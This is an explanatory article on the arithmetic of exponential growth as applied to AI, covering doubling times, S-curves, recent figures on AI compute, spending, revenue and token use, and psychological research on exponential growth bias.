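# Exponential growth in AI: why trends that multiply several-fold a year are hard to judge in advance

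## Growth factors, doubling times and S-curves

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in each equal period. A savings account that pays 7% a year grows exponentially, and so does a quantity that triples every year. Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) have been growing exponentially, at rates much closer to tripling than to 7% a year. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute (amount of calculation) used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

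Some people argue from such rates that AI in general can look minor for years and then matter a great deal within months, so anyone who judges it by its present size will misjudge it. Critics answer that fast growth always ends, or that the quantities growing fast are poor measures of what AI can do. Both sides rely on a small amount of arithmetic.

Most people think of growth as linear, with the same amount added each year. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of how long population and industry could go on expanding, gives the examples of a child who grows an inch a year and a miser who hides $10 a year under the mattress in its first chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*. If the miser instead puts $100 in a bank at 7%, it earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and a little over $8 in the third, because each year's interest is added to the sum that earns interest the next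 year.

### Converting growth factors to doubling times

The growth factor is a quantity's value divided by its value a year earlier, so 3× means that it triples in a year. Percentages can be confusing, since growth of 200% a year also means tripling. The 200% is added to the original 100%.

The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. With growth factor g, a quantity that starts at 1 stands at g^t after t years. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

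doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. For 3× a year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 7.6 months. Conversely, a doubling time of T months means an annual growth factor of 2^(12/T), so something that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3× a year.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
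|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07× (7%) | 10.2 years | 1.4× | 102 years |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× | 10 years |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 98× | 7.5 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 243× | 6.3 years |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 3,125× | 4.3 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× | 3 years |

Seemingly small differences between annual growth factors produce large gaps within a few years. If two quantities start equal and one grows 5× a year while the other grows 2.5×, the first is twice as large after one year and 32 times as large after five.

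Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, offers two rules of thumb. The first is that ten doublings make roughly a thousandfold increase (1,024), however long each doubling takes. The second is the "rule of 72", which estimates the number of periods in a doubling by dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period. This works at the low growth rates of savings accounts but not at the much higher rates seen in AI. For something growing 400% a year, or fivefold, the rule gives a doubling time of about two months, but the true figure is more than five months.

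### The pond

*The Nature of Exponential Growth* also retells a French riddle for children. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond completely on day 30. The owner decides to leave it alone until it covers half the water. On what day will that be? The answer is day 29, which leaves one day to save the pond.

On day 25 the lily covers one part in 32 of the pond, about 3%. On day 20 it covers about a thousandth, and on day 10 about a millionth. It passes 1% only between day 23 and day 24, so the owner sees almost nothing for more than three-quarters of the month, even though the plant is already growing at the rate that will fill the pond a week later.

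The example fits any exponential trend if days are replaced with doubling times. A measure at 3% of an important level is five doublings away from it, which takes five years at 2× a year, a little over three years at 3×, and 26 months at 5×.

Raising the limit on exponential growth delays reaching it only briefly. NSTA's *Exponential growth and doubling time*, a piece for science teachers, describes a population that doubles every minute and fills its bottle at noon. Adding three bottles quadruples the space, but all four are full by 12:02. *The Limits to Growth* applied the same calculation to minerals. It found that known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at constant use, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. At that growth rate, reserves five times as large would last only 154 years. The arithmetic is right, but the results depend on the assumptions behind it. The same table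 gave nine years for known gold reserves, yet mines are still producing gold half a century later.

### Why the curve has no knee

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve stays near the bottom and then appears to bend sharply upward. The physicist Modis (2012) argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that exponential curves have no real bend, because the apparent one moves earlier or later when the vertical scale changes. He was objecting to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who called the bend a "knee" and took it for the moment when a technological trend becomes explosive.

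For example, a quantity that triples every year is at a ninth of its final value two years before the chart ends, and at a twenty-seventh three years before. A chart that ends in 2024 therefore seems to bend around 2022, and extending it to 2027 moves the apparent bend to around 2025. Because 9 × 3^t = 3^(t+2), making the curve nine times taller is the same as sliding it two years to the left.

A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because equal distances on it represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth factor, and a slowdown makes the line less steep. But a straight line looks uneventful even when the latest year added more than all earlier years combined.

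### S-curves

No quantity multiplies for ever in a finite world. The usual alternative to the exponential is the S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard formula, the logistic curve, follows from a rule that Modis puts in words: the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. An epidemic behaves roughly like this, since each new infection needs somebody who has the disease and somebody who has yet to catch it. In symbols,

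X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before t₀ the second term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to exponential growth with a growth factor of e^a. At t₀ the curve stands at half its ceiling. This is the inflection point, the moment when growth per period is greatest and begins to fall.

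The next table compares an S-curve that has a ceiling of 1,000 with an exponential. Both almost exactly triple at first.

| Years from midpoint | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve's growth factor over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 37 | 36 | 2.9× |
| −2 | 111 | 100 | 2.8× |
| −1 | 333 | 250 | 2.5× |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 2.0× |
| +1 | 3,000 | 750 | 1.5× |
| +2 | 9,000 | 900 | 1.2× |

The two largest yearly additions, 250 each, come just before and just after the midpoint, when the growth factor has already dropped to 2 and then to 1.5. An industry can therefore have its largest yearly increase after its exponential phase has ended.

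Modis argues that nobody could confuse the two curves once the exponential is 15% above the S-curve, which happens when the S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling. That seems optimistic for AI. When a quantity triples every year, 15% is less than seven weeks' growth, and estimation errors could easily hide it. In Modis's own example, cumulative US oil production, an exponential fitted the data about as well as an S-curve until 1951, when the total had reached around 20% of its ceiling.

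### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that has built up over time, such as all the oil produced to date, and a flow is the amount added in a given period, such as the oil produced this year. Reports of "growth in AI computing" can refer to the stock of installed chips or to the flow of chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5× a year for the computing power of AI chips measures growth in quarterly sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) is about the stock, the world's total capacity counted in units of one Nvidia H100 processor.

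If a flow has multiplied by g every year for a long time, the accumulated stock also multiplies by g each year, and the past year's flow makes up (g − 1)/g of that stock (leaving aside chips that owners retire). That share is 60% at 2.5× and 80% at 5×. Slower growth has the same effect over longer periods. Meadows (1989) noted that world oil consumption grew by 7% a year until the 1970s, doubling every ten years, so the world used as much oil in each decade as in all previous history.

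The stock and the flow grow at different rates after growth in the flow changes. If chip sales had long grown 2.5× a year and then held level, the stock would still rise by 60% in the following year. When sales growth slows without stopping, the stock's growth also takes time to fall to the new rate. If sales had long grown 6× a year and then growth dropped at once to 2.5×, the stock would grow about 3.1× in the first year and 2.7× in the second.

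### The argument and two replies

The argument that AI will take people by surprise has four steps.

1. Some measure of AI, such as compute, revenue or the number of users, multiplies by a steady factor each year.
2. Effects depend on thresholds. A threshold is the level of capability, cost or reliability at which a technology becomes worth using for a given task, and below it little happens.
3. People judge what is coming by the present level or by the latest increase, and both are small until shortly before the threshold.
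4. The effects therefore arrive as a surprise, although the growth rate never changed.

Suppose a measure rises from 4% to 12% of a threshold in one year. An observer who expects it to gain another 8 points every year will predict that it reaches the threshold in eleven more years. If it keeps tripling every year, it will get there in a little under two.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people tend to expect change to be linear, so policymakers risk underestimating how rapid and disruptive AI will be. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recalls that dismissing language models was the norm when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and compares this to beachgoers carrying on as before while the sea draws back ahead of a tsunami. The arithmetic of exponential growth doesn't prove these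 observations about people, which need evidence from psychology.

Sceptics reply that the growth may stop first. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (another name for S-curves), but argues that this doesn't help because it gives no date. For a trend whose causes are completely unknown, he suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. On one simple version of that rule, a trend seven years old has a chance of 7/(7 + x) of surviving another x years, so it has a 50% chance of lasting seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The rule is meant for cases where nothing is known about the causes, but people do know something about what drives or limits AI's growth, such as what chips and power stations cost.

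This reply depends more on where the ceiling lies relative to the threshold. In the table above, the exponential passes 250 only about three months before the S-curve does, so the coming slowdown makes almost no difference for a threshold of 250. The S-curve reaches 900 about two years later than the exponential, and it never reaches 1,100. Modis concludes from several historical curves that at most 14-fold growth remains after any supposed knee, which he considers too little to be alarming. But whether a 14-fold increase is small depends on which thresholds lie within it, and his curves do not show that.

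The second reply is that the measure may not track what matters. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, can show which of two systems is better, but it shows much less reliably how much better. Depending on which tasks the designer chose, the same improvement can add more points on some parts of the scale than on others. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* therefore warns against using benchmark scores to infer that progress has sped up or slowed down. It considers time horizons more trustworthy because they have a natural unit. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI system is likely to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

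*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post from 2026, extends the doubt to time horizons. On the tasks that the research organisation METR uses to measure them, each additional 6% in the overall score goes with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same models therefore form a fairly straight line when plotted by score and an exponential curve when plotted by hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that single update would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI, which the post calls implausible. O'Neill and colleagues do treat time horizons as a direct measure, and take a doubling every seven months to mean that systems become over three times as capable each year and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. They add that the trend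 may not carry over to real-world tasks.

This objection applies only in part to counts of chips, dollars and users, since twice as many chips is twice as many. How much usefulness the extra chips add remains unclear. If usefulness rises with the logarithm of compute, a fivefold increase in compute every year adds the same amount of usefulness each year, and a graph of usefulness over time would be a straight line. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* tentatively favors money as the least bad of the available measures. The objection applies less to thresholds than to growth rates, because a firm can find out whether a system does a given job well enough at a given price without any general scale of capability. Predicting when a system will reach that threshold is harder, because extending the curve gives a date only if somebody has first worked out how far up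 the curve the job lies.

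## How fast AI compute, spending, revenue and use are growing

Researchers measure AI's growth in calculations, chips, dollars, users and units of text. The latest figures for annual growth range from about 1.5× to more than 7×, but they cover different periods and have very different margins of error.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year since 2020 is for the five language models with the most training compute at any given time. Our World in Data charts Epoch AI's wider database of "notable" models, such as those that set a new state of the art or found wide use, and puts growth at roughly 4.3× a year since 2010. The difference compounds, so five years at 5× produces about twice as much growth as five years at 4.3×.

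The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest estimate in the database, at about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶). But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025.

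Growth in training compute is the product of two other growth rates. The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the calculation that each dollar buys, so the growth factors multiply as well. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and that AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

That is close to the measured 5×. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, higher spending by companies accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper calculation for the rest.

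The close match is partly luck. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the figure for performance per dollar covers only the years since 2023. Performance per dollar barely changed from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* uses a longer-run improvement of about 30% a year, which would bring the product down to 4.6×.

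In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months (2.5× a year), while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore improved about 1.26× a year, which is closer to the longer-run figure. Training compute can grow faster than supercomputer performance because developers also train for longer.

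The biggest sites have grown faster than that. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3× a year. The record was equivalent to about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips then and 1.5 million by November 2026, at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

### Chips sold and chips installed

The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly 6×, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth is still slowing, but the evidence was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

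Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was also about 20% more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), put growth in the total capacity of installed chips at 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. That average includes the surge of 2023. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and *Data Insights* gives growth of 2.6× for the most recent year. One would expect a gradual decline like this after sales growth slowed.

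Even for the same chips, the growth rate depends on what they are used for. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew nearly twice as much as raw compute. (Inference means running a trained model.) Memory explains part of the difference. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the preceding text, and with long documents this fetching often takes longer than the calculation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put growth in total memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data, at 4.1× a year and growth in compute at 3.4×. Calculations per second can therefore understate growth in the capacity to run agents.

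### Spending by labs and cloud companies

The leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3× a year. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

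Anthropic's compute spending has grown by an average of 4× a year, but it rose faster within 2026. The company reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. If those figures are right, its spending more than tripled in half a year.

OpenAI's power use allows a partial check on these figures. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI converted this power into compute using chip specifications and a guess at the mix of chips, and estimated that compute grew about 4× a year. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending and plausible rental prices, was broadly similar. Outsiders know much less about labs inside larger companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google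 DeepMind's compute at 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

The labs rent most of their chips from cloud companies, whose investment has grown more slowly. Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) at the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, or 1.7×. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that this spending would reach nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI estimates that AI investment by all companies is nearly $1 trillion a year.

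If investment grows 1.7× a year and each dollar buys 1.49× as much computing power as the year before, the computing power that companies buy should grow about 2.5× a year, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. This check is rough because some of the money goes on buildings, leases and power contracts, and other companies buy chips too. Because each dollar buys more computing power every year, chip compute can more than double annually while investment takes nearly 16 months to double. Labs can increase their compute faster than this for a while by renting a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

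### Revenue

Of these measures, revenue has sped up most clearly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to make up most of the market for leading models.

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth factor since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
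| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× (annualised) |

The final factor, 7.5×, is a full-year projection from the first seven or so months of 2026, when combined revenue grew 3.5×. Growth seems to have slowed during that period. The run rate rose from $30 billion to around $55 billion in the first quarter, then took about four months to nearly double again. That is a drop in annualised growth from about 11× to 7×, though 7× is still well above the rate for 2025. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally, because the exact dates and amounts are uncertain.

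Coding agents drove much of the acceleration in revenue, and much of the new revenue went to Anthropic. Its annualized run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026, and was reportedly $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might already be slowing, since its revenue had grown at 7× a year since July 2025, down from 10× before that, but the run rate then more than tripled in a single quarter.

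The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only its share. For OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, that share was historically 20%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and a renegotiation in April 2026 ended it. Before that change, a customer who moved $100 of spending from OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft to Anthropic's models on another cloud would have reduced OpenAI's revenue by $20 and increased Anthropic's by $100. Combined revenue would have risen by $80 with no increase in the customer's spending.

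This inflates the combined total and probably its growth too, because Anthropic's share has been rising. But it can't explain most of the increase, because OpenAI's revenue tripled under its own, stricter method. A more basic weakness is that the series combines company disclosures with press reports, since both companies were private for most of the period. A run rate also assumes that recent sales will continue for a year, rather than measuring revenue already earned.

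Companies with large older businesses grow more slowly even when AI demand is strong. Pichai (2026), in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in a year, partly because of demand for AI infrastructure, while total revenue at its parent company, Alphabet, grew 24%. AI sales at such a company can multiply for some time before they change its overall growth rate much.

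### Users and tokens

The number of users has begun to level off in at least one large product, while the amount of text that models process, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), keeps multiplying. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) compiles both measures from Alphabet's quarterly results. The token figures cover the use of Google's own models by other companies' software.

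| Quarter | Gemini app monthly users | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 650 million | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | over 750 million | over 10 billion |
| Q1 2026 | – | 16 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 950 million | 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | over 1 billion | nearly 32 billion |

Over the year, the number of people using Google's AI rose by 54%, while its business customers' token use grew by a factor of about 4.5. In the final quarter, users rose by 5% and tokens by 40%. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on which measure is used. The two columns cover different customers, so dividing tokens by users would not give tokens per user.

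Total tokens equal the number of users times the requests each makes times the tokens in each request. The number of users is limited by population, but the other two factors can keep rising long after everyone has signed up. Agents raise both, because they send many requests without waiting for a person to type, and each request may include a long history of earlier steps. *Is a compute crunch coming?* reports that an average query has about 6,000 input tokens, while a typical coding agent request has around 25,000. Long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

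Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, an average of more than 20 million per employee per day. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices an outside customer would pay, is doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). That rate would multiply use about 4,000× if it continued for a year, so it is probably a short burst in one unusual workplace.

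Google also publishes the total number of tokens processed across all its products, including the AI summaries in its search engine. CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users* reports a rise from 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 to over 1.3 quadrillion in October, more than 20 times the level of a year earlier. By May 2026 the total was 3.2 quadrillion, according to AllMind's *Google's latest AI numbers are huge*. Growth since October was therefore about 5× a year, which is sharply slower than before but still very fast. Also in May 2026, Epoch AI put annual growth at around 10×, both for Google and for all providers combined.

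Tokens are a poor measure of work done, however. Most are input, and an agent may process the same instructions and files again at every step. A token from a small model counts the same as one from a model that costs many times more to run. Token counts can therefore rise quickly when companies switch to smaller models or add automatic summaries that few people read.

### The cost of a fixed level of performance

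Falling prices help explain how use can grow faster than spending. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

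Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely with the task and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price per token at equal performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study found that the cost of passing the mathematics benchmark MATH 500 fell 24.5-fold a year, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024. The cost per answer may also fall more slowly than the price per token, because a model that reasons at length can use far more tokens on each question. A 13-fold annual fall is a reasonable summary of these results, but a poor guide to the price of any particular job.

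These estimates are also for a fixed level of performance, but many customers switch to better models as soon as they appear. A firm that always buys the newest model may see its bill rise every year even though last year's performance has become very cheap. Axios describes the result as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total consumption because people find many more uses for the cheaper product. Hardware prices can rise at the same time. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year.

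### Which rates have sped up and which have slowed

Putting earlier and more recent rates side by side shows that they have not all moved in the same direction.

| Measure | Earlier annual growth | More recent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic run rate | 3.1× in 2024 | 7.5×, January to August 2026 |
| Compute of AI chips sold per quarter | about 6× in 2023 | 2.5× since 2024 |
| Tokens across Google's products | over 20× to October 2025 | about 5×, October 2025 to May 2026 |
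| Gemini app users | 1.5× to Q3 2026 | 1.2× at the pace of Q3 2026 |

Revenue growth sped up while growth in chip sales held roughly steady, so the labs are earning more from each unit of compute. Revenue can accelerate even as the number of users nears a ceiling, if each person uses and pays for more. A slowdown in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown in another.

The inputs to AI have multiplied every year, but at least one prominent measure of its abilities has sped up without growing exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the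 trend for reasoning models, but they note that this is only one data point.

"AI is growing exponentially" can lead to very different expectations, depending on which trend it describes. At 1.7× a year, cloud investment would roughly triple in two years. At 7.5× a year, the rate the labs' revenue recently reached, it would grow 56-fold in two years, to nearly $6 trillion a year.

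## Why people underestimate compound growth

People who argue that AI will surprise the public assume that most of us expect change to continue in a straight line. Psychologists have studied a version of this error since the 1970s. They call it exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compound growth by treating it as more linear than it is. Participants in their experiments judged pollution, savings and infections, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

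### The first experiments

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding study, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, in 1975. They showed people a series of numbers, such as a yearly index of pollution, and asked for an intuitive guess at a later value. A typical series in this research runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 after five more years. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one of the 1975 experiments, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

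A simple formula fitted the answers well. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b in each period, people extrapolate as though the factor were

αe^(βb)

Here β is the fraction of the true exponent that a person takes into account, and α accounts for some people guessing higher than others at any growth rate. Both equal 1 for someone who extrapolates perfectly. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), put β at about 0.20 for most of the 1975 participants when they saw numbers, and at 0.04 when they saw a graph.

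With α at 1, a β of 0.20 turns a true growth factor of 2.7 into 1.22. The forecast for five years ahead is then 403 instead of 22,026. The series will reach 403 after one year. Even a straight line through the last two points would give a higher forecast, 613, by adding the latest increase (93) five more times. But many people had an α slightly above 1, and an α of 1.1 raises the forecast to about 650.

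Seeing more of an exponential series doesn't seem to help people extrapolate it, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978 in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. On their account, people correctly apply a constant growth factor, but the factor they use is much too small. In their version of the pond riddle, people watched duckweed spread over a pond, predicted when it would be full, and made the same kind of error.

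### Falling series

Timmers and Wagenaar wanted a way to present growth that ordinary people could follow, so they tried showing it as a decline. For example, a growing population means less land per person, and rising prices mean that a dollar buys fewer litres of petrol. They gave 35 students in Utrecht 30 seconds for each of 21 falling series, which covered the years 1971 to 1975.

Some of the students predicted the value each falling series would reach in 1980 if nothing stopped the trend. The median student's β was between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of students were about right, and the worst quarter did hardly better than people had with rising series. Another group, which estimated when each series would fall to a given level, was even more accurate.

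Falling series are probably easier because most of the change has already happened in the numbers people see, and the answer must lie between the last number and zero. With a rising series, the answer can be a hundred times larger than any number shown. The results also suggest that people don't simply extend a straight line. Repeating the latest drop in a series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 would take it below zero within a year, but students tended to guess too high when a series fell fast.

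In AI, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops 13-fold a year. The Utrecht results suggest that people would extrapolate falling costs like this better than a rising count of chips or tokens.

### Confidence and calculators

People who know they are bad at compound growth can look for help. To test whether people know this about themselves, Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, recruited 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California. The students answered 32 questions about investments without a calculator and could earn up to $25 for accuracy. They also stated how much they would pay for the correct answer.

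Students who had no help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70 for it. In all, 86% were overconfident, and those with the largest errors tended to be the most overconfident.

Levy and Tasoff scored each student's grasp of compounding from 0, for someone who expects only simple interest, to 1, for someone who gets it right. The average was 0.65. At 10% interest, $100 grows to $673 in 20 years, compared with $300 if only the original $100 earned interest. A person with a score of 0.65 would expect about $422, missing two-thirds of what compounding adds. About a third of people in representative US samples ignore compounding altogether, compared with 16% of these students.

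The students who received a spreadsheet had been willing to pay $4.59 for it, but they earned only 14 cents more than those who did not receive one, which was not a significant difference.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, help explain why tools can help less than expected. They separated arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, such as not knowing which calculation to do. Their 76 participants, all second-year business students in Germany, answered 14 household finance questions, first in their heads and then with a pocket calculator.

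Without the calculator, the students thought their answers had, on average, a 37% chance of being within 10% of the correct value, but only 8% were. On the simplest questions, about the growth of a single investment, the calculator raised that share from 11% to 89%. On the hardest, such as the final value of a savings plan with yearly contributions, the share rose only from 2% to 10%, while the students put their chances at 59%. They offered around €8.50 for the calculator at every level of difficulty, though its real value to them fell from €8.23 on the simplest questions to €1.62 on the hardest.

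When students had to work back from a final sum to the starting amount, they erred in the opposite direction, typically guessing 41% too high. If you underestimate growth, you will think a large sum must have started out larger than it did.

### Percentages and doubling times

The early spread of COVID-19 was an exponential process that the whole public was following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the total number of cases on each of five days in March 2020 that had already passed. The average guesses rose almost linearly. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Because participants were estimating past cases, doubts about whether the growth would last can't explain the error.

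Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether describing the same growth differently would help people estimate it. In late March 2020 they told 227 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. One group read the growth rate as a percentage and the other as a doubling time. Both groups estimated the number of cases after 30 days, without a calculator.

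| Growth as the students read it | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

Doubling times helped a great deal, probably because they turn a hard calculation into a few easy steps. For example, thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, which multiply the starting number roughly a thousandfold. Even so, the median answer for the faster epidemic was only about a quarter of the correct one. Knowing about the bias didn't protect people much either. Schonger and Sele asked participants how others would do, and 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group expected most of them to guess too low.

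The students did even worse when they judged the effect of slower growth. Cutting the daily growth rate from 26% to 9% would avoid about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 in the percentage group and 82,000 in the doubling-time group. An earlier report of the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), compares these estimates with the gap between each student's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. Among students who were first asked about slowing the disease, 66% of the percentage group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave an estimate smaller than that gap.

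Anyone thinking about a slowdown in AI could make the same mistake and underestimate how much difference a lower growth factor makes over several years. Reports on AI often use growth factors such as 5× a year, which Schonger and Sele did not test. Converting them to doubling times, such as "doubles about every five months", seems a sensible precaution.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

A chart lets people see growth without calculating it, but researchers disagree about which vertical scale works best. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale reduced the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021)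 also found that people who saw epidemic curves on a logarithmic scale made better estimates.

In a 2020 experiment by Romano and colleagues, however, people had much more trouble describing and predicting growth on a logarithmic chart than on a linear one. Menge and colleagues reported in 2018 that even professional ecologists read linear charts more accurately.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that these studies disagreed because they set different tasks. They gave 95 students in Vilnius either a linear or a logarithmic chart of made-up COVID-19 figures for three countries. The students answered three questions about reading the chart and two about predicting what would come next. They made more reading errors with the logarithmic scale and more prediction errors with the linear one.

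Both results make sense. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis is about 316, but someone who reads the axis as linear will say roughly 500. Numbers are easy to read on a linear axis, but an early outbreak looks flat, even if it is growing as fast as another country's did a few days before. A short lesson reduced the errors on both kinds of chart. For AI trends, a logarithmic chart is therefore better for seeing where a growth rate leads, provided that readers know how the axis works.

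### A criticism of the early evidence

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that researchers have too readily trusted a seminal study of how people extrapolate exponential growth. He calls the study "seriously flawed", though other researchers increasingly cite it. He thinks the case shows how easily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth.

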